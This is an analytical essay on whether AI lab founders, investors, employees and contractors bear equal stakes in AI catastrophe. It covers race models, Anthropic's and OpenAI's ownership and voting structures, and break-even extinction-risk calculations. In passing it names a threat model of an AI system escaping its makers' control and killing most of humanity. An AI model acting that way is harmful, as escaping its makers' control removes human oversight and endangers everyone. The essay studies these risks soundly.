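# Unequal stakes among founders, investors and staff at AI labs

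## The shared-fate argument and how to test it

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind. In May 2023 the heads of all three signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and all three companies kept building AI systems. Many people take comfort from the shared-fate argument, which holds that AI developers will be careful to avoid such a catastrophe because they would die in it along with everyone else.

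Two statements in September 2026 raised new doubts about the argument. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned and said that both were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%. He still works there, though he would share that outcome. Franzen (2026) recounts both statements in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*.

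### The argument at its strongest

Lab leaders have partners, children and plans for old age. Their wealth, including any controlling stake in a company, would be worthless if humanity went extinct. They also know more about their own systems than almost anyone outside their labs. People in that position would not build something they expected to kill them. Airline passengers trust the pilot for a similar reason, since the pilot is on the same plane.

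Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talks about himself in these terms. People often ask him whether fatherhood makes him feel more responsible for not destroying the world. He answered that avoiding this is his "highest order bit", a programmer's phrase for what matters most, Fox News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes his interviewer doesn't let her...*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an engineer's version of the argument in 2023, TechSpot reported: "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it". In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he likened the fear of a sudden AI takeover to a fear that someone would put a thousand people on an untested transatlantic jet, which he thought nobody would be stupid enough to do.

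People use the shared-fate argument to predict that the labs will stop if the danger becomes real, and to infer, since the labs have not stopped, that the danger must be small. The inference is weaker than the prediction, because people can carry on for many reasons besides believing the work is safe.

### What has to be true for it to work

Shared fate protects the public only if the harm would reach the people who decide, they believe it would, their own choice changes the risk, and no gain outweighs the loss. Defenders of the argument rarely state these conditions, and each can fail separately.

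Extinction by definition affects everyone, but rich people may escape lesser harms by moving away from a disaster, paying for better medical care or living off savings while an industry collapses. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, makes a commercial version of the shared-fate argument. In Eastern Eye's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance*, he says that his company's success depends on safe deployment and that without it "our value would be diminished". That gives Nvidia a reason to avoid harms that customers notice and punish, but much less reason to avoid harms that fall on people who buy nothing from Nvidia or that arrive after a shareholder has sold.

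Beliefs about the risk vary enormously. Huang puts the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero, and a person who thinks this has no private motive for caution about extinction, even if he would hate to die. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent. But stating a number is different from acting on it. At a TED conference in April 2025, the host, Chris Anderson, asked Altman whether he would press a button that would probably give his son a wonderful life but carried a 10% chance of destroying him. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Altman said that he would not press it and did not feel he was doing so with his work. He may simply think the real risk is far below 10%. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests another explanation, that people can accept an argument in the abstract and never feel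 that it applies to their own family. The piece appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and it presents this explanation as a guess. Outsiders have no good way to check it.

When people told Altman that having a child would improve his decisions for humanity, he replied that he had already wanted to get it right, Fortune (2025) reported. If he is right about himself, having more at stake as a father did not make him more cautious.

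The premise that a leader's own choice changes the risk is where theorists have done the most damage. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all human cognitive work. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, π the probability that the system turns out safe, and D the cost of a catastrophe to each player. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

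- Going first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: −(1 − π)D

A player deploys when going first beats coming second. The catastrophe term appears on both sides of that comparison and cancels, so the condition is πV > I. If, for illustration, π is 0.8 and I is 1, each player deploys once the prize V exceeds 1.25, whether D is 10 or 10,000. But when D is 10, deployment has a positive expected value only if V exceeds 3.75. When V is between 1.25 and 3.75, both players race to deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as D grows.

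Tan's result depends on the assumption that the rival in the AGI race will deploy anyway, and just as dangerously. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that holds its fire survives, so waiting is worth zero instead of −(1 − π)D, and the threshold for striking first rises with the damage. If a leader in the AGI race could delay the rival, or gain both sides another year of safety research, the fear of death would again affect the decision. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of moving first, but the players in that model choose before the race has begun. Tan also models states and assumes they are risk-neutral, which a chief executive with a family may not be.

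Things get worse if a leader thinks the rival is less careful. Suppose she gives her own system a 0.8 chance of being safe and the rival's 0.7. Going first then also reduces her expected losses by a tenth of D. With D at 10, that reduction is worth 1, which fully offsets the downside of deploying, so she should deploy however small the prize. Tan calls this extra term the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so by this logic the person who most fears the catastrophe has the most reason to hurry.

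Amodei's public position resembles this. He told CNN that the industry should slow down and that the odds depend on which path it takes, but that if "we go too slow", "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology", according to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) traces the same motive through the industry's history, in which distrust of DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI, and distrust of OpenAI helped bring about Anthropic and xAI. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian MPs that the chief executives are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally "don't believe that's possible", according to the record on openparliament.ca. But that belief can change, and in September 2026 Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably to Amodei's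 call for a slower pace, as Financial Express reported in *'Scaring people is unnecessary'*. If rivals can bind one another to a slower pace, shared fate starts to restrain them again.

Whether people accept a risk of death also depends on what they stand to gain. In Häggström's example, a taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening bridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the founders of AI labs stand to gain more than five minutes. *Making Sense of the Death Race* lists wealth, status and the chance to be among the "god-kings of Earth", though it argues that such calculation explains less than optimism and habit do. It also quotes Musk, who said that even if AI turned out badly he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Fear of losing a race can also lead people to accept the risk. *Superintelligence and the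 Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative is to lag behind a rival. A person's break-even risk is the highest probability of death they would accept in exchange for the gain.

### Four groups and three kinds of outcome

"AI developers" is too broad a category for testing the shared-fate argument, so this section distinguishes four groups. Founders are the people who started a lab and still lead it; hired chief executives are a separate case. Major investors are firms, funds and individuals outside the staff who hold large stakes. Equity-holding employees own shares, options or stock units worth much more than their yearly salary. Ordinary staff, including contractors such as the data workers who write and grade training examples, have little or no equity.

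The possible outcomes also differ. A catastrophe could be an AI system that escapes its makers' control and kills most of humanity. Unequal economic gains could mean that a lab's product replaces a country's call-centre workers while the lab's shareholders grow rich from the savings. Concentrated power could mean that a few people command AI systems able to do the work of soldiers and officials, and no longer need anyone else's cooperation to rule. Franzen fears people using AI to oppress and kill other people more than he fears extinction. The shared-fate argument barely applies to that danger, since the people giving the orders would be the ones who gain.

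### How people own a piece of a lab

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Its value rises and falls with the company's, and it usually carries a vote, although some companies issue classes of shares with extra votes or none.

Employees more often start with options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, called the strike price. Suppose an engineer receives 10,000 options with a strike price of $5. If the shares rise to $85, she can pay $50,000 for shares worth $850,000, a gain of $800,000 before tax. If they fall to $3, she can leave the options unused and lose no money, while someone who had bought 10,000 shares at $5 would be down $20,000. An option therefore gives its holder most of the benefit of a risky bet and little of the loss, which weakens the claim that equity makes staff careful.

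A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the holder a share at no charge, so it is worth something as long as the share is. Private companies often deliver the shares only after they list on a stock market or are sold.

Both kinds of award normally vest, meaning that the employee comes to own the promised equity over time. On a common four-year schedule, a quarter vests at the end of the first year and the rest vests monthly over the next three. If the engineer resigns after 18 months, she keeps 3,750 of her options and loses 6,250. With the shares at $85, resigning costs her $500,000.

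Staff cannot easily sell their shares until the company lists them, but a tender offer gives them an organised chance to sell some to a buyer. If the engineer exercises 1,000 options and sells the shares in a tender offer, she has $80,000 before tax. This money is banked wealth, which she keeps whatever later happens to the company. After a listing, a lock-up bars insiders from selling some or all of their shares, often for about six months. Each sale makes a person's wealth depend less on the lab's future, so two people who received the same grant can end up with very different exposure.

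### Three ways to compare exposure

A group's exposure to an outcome is how much worse off the outcome would leave it, after counting its gains and its means of protection. People arguing about who has "the most to lose" tend to switch between three versions of exposure: the size of the loss, the loss compared with the gain the group expects, and the loss compared with the group's control, meaning its power to decide what the lab trains, releases or stops.

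People at the same lab can have very different stakes in a decision. Suppose a lab is deciding whether to release a system early. Success would raise the lab's value, but failure would ruin it, and its contractors would lose a year's work. An engineer there holds stock options, which carry no votes until she exercises them.

| Group member | Loss if it fails | Gain if it succeeds | Share of votes | Loss per $1 of gain | Loss per percentage point of votes |
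|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | $2 billion | $20 billion | 40% | $0.10 | $50 million |
| Major investor | $1 billion | $4 billion | 10% | $0.25 | $100 million |
| Engineer with options | $4 million | $8 million | none | $0.50 | no votes |
| Contractor | $40,000 | $2,000 | none | $20 | no votes |

The founder has the most dollars at risk of anyone at the lab, and the contractor has the fewest. The order reverses when losses are compared with possible gains, because the founder risks ten cents for each dollar she might win, while the contractor risks twenty dollars. The founder is also the least exposed relative to her control, since the engineer and the contractor have no vote on the risks they bear. Dollar amounts also overstate the founder's sacrifice, because she may have banked enough to live well after losing $2 billion, while the contractor may miss the rent after a much smaller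 loss.

The shared-fate argument relies on the size of the loss, which in an extinction is nearly equal for everyone because everyone dies. But a person deciding whether to take a risk weighs the loss against the gain, and someone who wants to be careful can act on that only if they have some control over the decision. Control also bears on fairness. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2018) sorts the people a decision affects into those exposed to the risk, those who benefit and those who decide, and then looks for troubling combinations of these roles. The contractor, who bears the risk, gains almost nothing and decides nothing, is an obvious candidate.

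To assess a lab, an analyst first measures what each group owns and controls, then compares how exposed the groups are to each kind of outcome. The analyst next checks whether exposure has made the people in charge careful. These findings help the analyst judge what can be inferred from staff dissent and whether an employee who saw a danger would report it.

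## Measuring what each group owns and controls

Anthropic is the best-documented of the AI labs because it went public in November 2026. To list in the United States, a company must file a prospectus, called an S-1, that discloses what its directors, senior executives and largest shareholders own. The Anthropic figures here come mostly from news reports of its S-1 and the later amendments.

The value of a stake depends on the share price, and Anthropic's moved a lot on its first day of trading. The company sold shares at $83. Trading opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. A stake worth $10 million at the offer price was worth $13.4 million at the opening and $11.7 million at the close. Dollar values below use the $83 offer price unless another price appears beside them.

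Sources also imply different share counts. Cameron puts the company's value at the close at $1.27 trillion, which implies about 13.1 billion shares. *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, in International Business Times Australia, puts it at $1.75 trillion, which implies about 18 billion. That figure also counts options and restricted shares that staff have not yet converted into ordinary shares. The ownership percentages below use the smaller count; using the larger one would reduce every stake by more than a quarter.

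### The founders' shares

Seven co-founders run Anthropic: Dario Amodei (chief executive), his sister Daniela Amodei (president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Their stakes are nearly equal. Financial Express reported that each had between 240.6 million and 244.2 million shares before the offering, including a small number of options and restricted stock units. Dario Amodei sold 3,378,378 shares, 1.4% of his holding, for about $280 million before tax. He kept shares worth $19.7 billion, and his wealth now changes by $237 million for each one-dollar change in the share price.

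Each of the seven founders sold the same number of shares. That number equals $250 million divided by $74, the middle of Anthropic's advertised price range, so they seem to have chosen a dollar amount first and calculated the number of shares from it. Together they sold 23.6 million shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* gives the same total for all existing shares on offer, so it appears that nobody else sold in the offering itself.

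The $280 million is tiny compared with a stake of almost $20 billion, but a founder who had banked it would still be very rich if the remaining shares became worthless.

Some reports put Dario Amodei's holding at 245.3 million shares. That figure includes 4.6 million shares that he can vote but that belong to donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. Those shares count towards his control but not his wealth. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, but they keep the votes until they transfer the shares.

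Together the seven kept about 1.67 billion shares, worth $139 billion. That is about 13% of the company.

### Amazon, Google and the venture funds

Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic after the listing and Google owns 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's 1.92 billion shares were worth about $159 billion at the offer price, and Google's stake about $149 billion. Amazon also has convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for shares. It would own 23.8% if it converted all of them, but it chose to stay under an ownership cap and keep the rest as notes.

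Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic at low prices. Their notes convert to shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the investment, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). An investor who paid $5.05 a share would still be in profit if the share price fell by 90%.

Amazon and Google could survive a collapse in Anthropic's value, though it would hurt them. Just before the listing, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about 5% of Amazon's own market value, and Google's about 4% of the value of its parent, Alphabet. Both companies also sell computing to Anthropic, so they earn money from its growth as suppliers as well as owners.

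Venture capital funds have much more at stake in a single company. Menlo Ventures invested about $1 billion and Spark Capital invested $777 million. Reports from before the listing put their stakes at $14 billion and $7 billion, respectively. These numbers are less reliable than the founders' because the prospectus names outside investors with less than 5% only if they are selling.

The partners who run venture funds mostly invest other people's money and usually keep about a fifth of the profit. A fifth of Menlo's reported $13 billion gain would be $2.6 billion. If the investment had failed, the fund's clients would have borne most of the loss. A partner's position is therefore a bit like that of an employee with stock options, who shares in the gains but loses little if the company fails.

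### What employees hold

Anthropic's employees had about 1.8 billion options at an average strike price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron. At the offer price, the options were worth 1.8 billion × ($83 − $2.91), or $144 billion, and the other awards were worth 1.1 billion × $83, or $91 billion. The total is about $235 billion, more than the founders and Spark have combined.

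CNBC got a similar total of $232 billion and divided it by Anthropic's 5,300 employees, which gives about $44 million each. Almost no employee's stake is close to that average. Former employees normally keep whatever vested before they left, so some of the money probably belongs to people who aren't among the 5,300. The total may also miss shares that staff already own because they exercised their options earlier.

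People who joined Anthropic early hold most of the staff's equity. The company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the current staff arrived after that. Options from 2023 and earlier have an average strike price of 52 cents. *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, in International Business Times UK, reports that Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, told CNN that being early mattered more than being senior.

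Hill estimates that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million in equity, up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million and about 600 hold more than $100 million. If those numbers are right, about 2,500 employees, nearly half the staff, hold less than $10 million each. Together they would own less than $25 billion, or at most 11% of the pool.

Anthropic did not disclose what individual employees own, so all of these figures are outside estimates from models, and they do not quite agree. International Business Times UK describes the 2,800 as additional to the 600, which would put 3,400 people above $10 million. Sacra, a research firm, estimates that only about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million. Much of the gap between Sacra's and Hill's estimates probably comes from vesting. Sacra counts only vested equity, before tax, while Hill's 96% figure would be hard to reach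 without counting unvested equity, since so many employees joined recently.

Vesting also determines what people would lose by leaving. On 30 September 2026 the gains on staff options were $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. (The $119 billion is lower than the $144 billion above because it implies a share price of about $69.) Staff would normally lose the other $46 billion if they all resigned, along with any of the 1.1 billion other awards that had not vested. Benson said that Anthropic had lost very few employees, and that staff understood what they could give up by leaving.

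Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, was hired in 2024 and received 14 million options at $1.30. At the offer price, the grant was worth about $1.1 billion, or about a seventeenth of a founder's stake. The ownership table in the prospectus lists only 9.5 million shares for him, mostly options. Such tables normally leave out options that the holder cannot exercise within 60 days, so his real stake may well be larger. He sold nothing in the offering.

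At the other end of the pay scale, Anthropic advertised an administrative business partner job in May 2024 at $140,000 to $190,000, with equity as a major part of the pay. If Hill is even roughly right, nearly everyone on the payroll counts as an equity-holding employee, so Anthropic's ordinary staff, those without equity, are mostly people who are not on the payroll.

Entry prices differ enormously among the people who now own the same share:

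| Holder | Typical price per share | Value at $83 for each $1 of that price |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with options from 2023 or earlier | $0.52 | $160 |
| Amazon or Google, on the cheaper notes | $2.09 | $40 |
| Average employee option | $2.91 | $29 |
| Amazon or Google, on the dearer notes | $5.05 | $16 |
| Buyer in the offering | $83 | $1 |

A buyer in the offering loses money if the share price falls below $83, while an employee with average options still has a gain at $4. Staff could lose a great deal on paper, but few early employees could end up poorer than when they joined.

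### Who can turn shares into money, and when

Anthropic's staff could sell some of their shares for cash while the company was still private. In a 2025 buyback, current and former employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By the time the company was planning its listing, buybacks and employee sales had totaled billions of dollars, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026).

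After the listing, founders face a stricter lock-up than everyone else. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* sets out the schedule in detail. These are its main dates for insiders, together with the percentages for staff that International Business Times Australia gives:

| Date | Founders | Other employees |
|---|---|---|
| In the offering | about $280 million each | apparently nothing |
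| First trading day | nothing more | up to 10% of holdings |
| After results for 2026 | nothing more | up to another 35% |
| After first-quarter 2027 results, or 180 days after the prospectus if sooner | up to 29% of locked holdings | further releases |
| After third-quarter 2027 results, or 365 days after the prospectus if sooner | the rest | further releases |

Staff can sell a larger fraction of their holdings sooner than founders can, although founders can later sell far more in dollars. Suppose a researcher holds $10 million in shares restricted only by the lock-up. She could sell $1 million worth on the first day and, at the same price, another $3.5 million after the annual results. A founder has to wait about six months after the offering, but Dario Amodei could then sell 29% of his remaining shares for about $5.7 billion. These are the maximum amounts they could sell, and nobody outside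 the company knows how many people will sell.

Employees may be able to get cash without selling their shares by borrowing against them to buy a house, as Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* points out. Unlike money from a sale, a loan must still be repaid if the shares collapse. An employee with a large mortgage of this kind would have more reason than before to care about the share price.

### Votes at Anthropic

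Anthropic has separated votes from claims on its profits by creating five classes of shares, which Financial Express describes:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and funds | yes | one per share, 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | no | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | no | elects and removes a majority of the board |
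| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | yes | none, except where the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | no | a narrow set of matters |

Founder LLC's members are the seven co-founders. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can direct 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Wise also notes that Benjamin Mann is not a member, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and the company concedes that people often call him a co-founder.

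Each founder's Class A shares add about 1.6% of the votes. If all seven founders agree, they cast about 61% of general votes with about 13% of the company's shares. Amazon and Google own more than twice as much of the company as the founders do but have no ordinary votes.

General votes cover shareholder proposals and the election of some directors, but not what the company trains next month. The founders have that power through their jobs. Besides the Amodeis, Brown is chief compute officer, Kaplan is chief science officer and McCandlish is chief architect. The share register does not show this kind of control, which is probably the more important kind at most labs.

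Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to restrain the people who own and control the company. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company and says the trust helps keep Anthropic's governance in line with its mission. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the trust's power to elect directors would grow over time to a majority of the board.

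The trustees have no stake, but directors can have one. Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, holds Anthropic shares worth $14.6 million, and Christopher Liddell, a former White House official, holds restricted stock units worth about $780,000. They make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Their stakes are small compared with the founders', but the directors with special responsibility for catastrophic risk still get richer when the share price rises. Major investors are also represented on the board, through Yasmin Razavi, a partner at Spark Capital.

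### What the trust and the founders can do to each other

The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that it would have to act through the directors it elects, and replace them if they refused. The founders' 50.1% gives them no vote in electing those directors. So on paper, trustees with no money in Anthropic can have its chief executive removed.

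Critics doubted for years that the trust could do this. Before the listing, Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule the trust or change its terms, a concern raised in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, and the company had not published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still end the trust.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as now allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. Employees would presumably vote through the Class E shares, since these carry votes only on a narrow set of matters. If this reading is right, employees would decide a dispute between the founders and the trust. But most of them would have millions of dollars at stake, so the trust could not count on their support if it wanted to stop a profitable model for safety reasons.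 Some employees joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, though, and might side with the trust.

The trust gains power if enough founders leave. According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them. Membership seems to depend on staying at the company, because Financial Express reports that each "continuing" founder has a vote. A board could perhaps end the founders' control by dismissing five of them, but this would take about 18 months, and the remaining founders and the staff could try to overrule the trust in the meantime.

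Nobody at Anthropic is completely free to stop training, however many votes they hold. The company has contracts for more than $600 billion of computing, some of which require payment whether or not it uses the computing. It had $112 billion in cash at the end of June and raised $81 billion in the listing. A pause in training would reduce revenue before it reduced expenses, so any director who proposed one would have to explain how the company could pay for it.

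### OpenAI

OpenAI also puts its business under an organization with a public mission, but that organization has a financial stake in the business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI said at the time that the foundation held about 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Funding rounds since then will have changed these percentages.

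The OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove every director of the corporation, whereas Anthropic's trust chooses only a majority. This greater formal power may not mean stronger oversight, because the foundation's ability to pay for its charitable work depends on OpenAI's value, and at the time of the restructuring almost the same people sat on both boards, including Sam Altman. Legal power over a chief executive can also fail in practice. The nonprofit's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he was back within five days.

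Unlike Anthropic's founders, Altman has control over his company without having much of his wealth in it. He told US senators in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and his fortune comes from other investments. If that is still true, he would lose his position and reputation but little of his money if OpenAI failed financially. The financial part of the shared-fate argument therefore applies much less to him than to the Amodeis, although that does not make him reckless.

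OpenAI's staff have had more chances to sell shares than Anthropic's. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Asianet Newsable, citing The Information, described Anthropic's staff share sales as smaller than OpenAI's. An OpenAI employee who sold heavily in 2025 may have a smaller financial stake in the company than a colleague who received the same grant and kept all of it.

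OpenAI also reduced what a new employee loses by quitting early. Under a one-year cliff, which is common among start-ups, someone who leaves after eleven months keeps no equity. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI shortened the wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it that December. If a new hire with a $2 million grant that vests monthly over four years resigned in protest after five months, she would keep nothing under a six-month or one-year cliff. Without a cliff, she would keep about $208,000 but still give up almost $1.8 million.

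In June 2026, when Anthropic filed for a stock market listing first, Fortune described OpenAI's listing as expected. One critic of OpenAI's structure told the magazine that if the structure lowered the share price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general, whose consent it had needed in 2025, to modify their agreement. The foundation's powers could then change just as staff and investors became able to sell large holdings.

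### Labs inside Google and Meta

Google DeepMind's founders sold the lab to Google in 2014. Demis Hassabis still leads it, but he answers to Alphabet's chief executive, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold ultimate voting power. They own shares with ten votes each and together cast slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg casts about 60% of the votes with about 13% of the shares. The ratio is almost the same at Anthropic, where seven people share the power.

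Researchers at Alphabet's and Meta's AI labs usually receive stock units in the whole company. The shares trade every day, so staff can build wealth steadily by selling as their units vest, subject to the usual restrictions around financial results. The advertising business supports the share price even if an AI model fails. These researchers are unlikely to gain as much as an early Anthropic employee, but they would still lose unvested units by leaving, which gives them a financial reason not to speak out.

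### Contractors

Some contractors earn very little. TIME reported in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing company, had paid workers in Kenya between about $1.32 and $2 an hour after tax to label violent and abusive text for OpenAI. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work under its contracts. At $2 an hour, someone working 2,000 hours a year would take home $4,000.

Pay varies widely with skill. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train AI models, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. At $85 an hour, 2,000 hours of work would bring in $170,000, about the same as the salary in Anthropic's advertisement for an administrative business partner. But contract work often ends at short notice, and it leaves the specialist with no shares.

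The table brings the groups together, with Anthropic supplying most of the figures because it has disclosed the most.

| Group | Typical holding | Banked wealth | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founder | $19.7 billion in shares | about $280 million before tax from the offering, plus any earlier sales | one of seven votes on the Class F share, about 1.6% of votes in person, and a senior post |
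| Altman at OpenAI | none, by his 2023 testimony | a fortune from other investments | chief executive and director |
| Amazon or Google | about $150 billion in Anthropic shares | nothing from the offering | no ordinary votes, but influence as a supplier |
| Venture fund | $7 billion for Spark, $14 billion for Menlo, by reports before the listing | depends on earlier sales | one vote per share; a Spark partner is a director |
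| Anthropic employee with equity | more than $10 million for about half the staff, by Hill's estimate | up to $2 million from the 2025 buyback; up to 10% of holdings from the first trading day | one vote per Class A share, plus Class E votes on a few matters |
| Contractor | none | savings from wages of about $2 to $85 an hour | none |

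## Comparing exposure to extinction and lesser catastrophes

Extinction would kill everyone at a lab, but the gains from taking that risk are much less equal. If a lab builds advanced AI and nobody dies, a founder might become a thousand times richer, while a data worker might earn the same wage as before. The break-even risk quantifies this difference.

### Calculating the break-even risk

Economists use the word "utility" for a number that measures how good a person's life is to them. Let death have a utility of 0. A person who refuses the gamble keeps their present life, worth u(now). A person who accepts it dies with probability p and otherwise gets a better life, worth u(after), so the gamble is worth (1 − p) × u(after). The two options are equally good when

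p = 1 − u(now) / u(after)

If success would make someone's life twice as good, for example, their break-even risk is 50%.

The formula requires a figure for how much life is worth compared with money. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones values the life of a 40-year-old American, with perhaps 40 years left, at about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

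The answer also depends on how quickly extra money loses its appeal, which economists measure with a number called risk aversion. Let c be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's. Jones's figure of 6 then gives these formulas:

- Risk aversion of 1 (log utility): u(c) = 6 + ln c. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount.
- Risk aversion of 2: u(c) = 7 − 1/c. Every doubling covers half the remaining distance to a ceiling of 7.

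Suppose success multiplies a founder's wealth and spending by 1,000, and her present life has a utility of 6 under both log utility and a risk aversion of 2. With log utility, success would raise her utility to 6 + 6.9 = 12.9, so her break-even risk would be 1 − 6/12.9, or 54%. With a risk aversion of 2, success would raise it to only 6.999, so her break-even risk would be 14%.

The table repeats this for other people, using made-up but plausible gains. The diversified investor is someone whose whole portfolio would rise by 20%.

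| Person | Wealth multiplied by | Risk aversion 0.7 | Risk aversion 1 | Risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 1,000 | 79% | 54% | 14% |
| Engineer with equity | 10 | 36% | 28% | 13% |
| Diversified investor | 1.2 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Contractor on an unchanged wage | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With log utility, the founder would accept nearly twice the engineer's risk. With a risk aversion of 2, they would accept almost the same risk, because a tenfold gain raises the engineer's utility to 6.9, close to the maximum of 7. Even infinite wealth would then justify a risk of only one in seven. The contractor should refuse any risk of death unless AI would improve his life in some way other than raising his wages.

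Economists disagree about which column is right. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses values from 0.7 to 2 and says this range comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. Jones prefers values above 1 because, at 1 or below, people would accept any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing. A deeper problem, which *The Economics of p(doom)* acknowledges, is that economists developed these formulas to describe choices about spending, such as whether to consume now or later, and people may not think about extinction the same way.

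The formula also gives absurd results for very poor people. With a risk aversion of 2, utility falls below zero once someone consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. The formula therefore implies that a Kenyan data worker who takes home $4,000 would be better off dead. For this reason, the contractor in the table must have a roughly American income.

Jones built his model to work out how much risk a society should accept when everyone shares the gain. In his main example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. Society should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Today it is worth six times. With log utility, reaching that point takes 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction.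 With a risk aversion of 2, it takes four and a half years, over which consumption rises 57% and the total risk of extinction is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, society shouldn't start at all.

In Jones's model, everyone gets the same raise. At a real lab, the founder could become a thousand times richer from a project that leaves most people's incomes about the same. A risk that is worth it for her could then be much too high for nearly everyone else who would die with her.

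### Founders who are already rich

Jones points out that rich people should be less willing to gamble with their lives, because they have more to lose and extra money does less for them. Suppose the founder has already become a thousand times richer, has banked the money, and could double her fortune by continuing. Her break-even risk is now about 5% with log utility and 0.007%, or one in 14,000, with a risk aversion of 2.

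Engineers who are already well paid should be more careful too. Jones's figure of 6 describes an average American. For an engineer who already spends five times the average, a tenfold gain would justify a 23% risk with log utility, but only a 2.6% risk with a risk aversion of 2.

Anthropic's founders have not cashed out most of their wealth. After giving away 80% of his shares, as he has pledged, Dario Amodei would have about $4.2 billion for himself, 15 times the $280 million he took out in the listing. This ignores tax and assumes the shares hold their value. If he spends 3% of his wealth each year, the $280 million alone would let him spend $8.4 million a year, 210 times the average American's consumption. His break-even risk for the other $3.9 billion would be about 19% with log utility and 0.06% with a risk aversion of 2.

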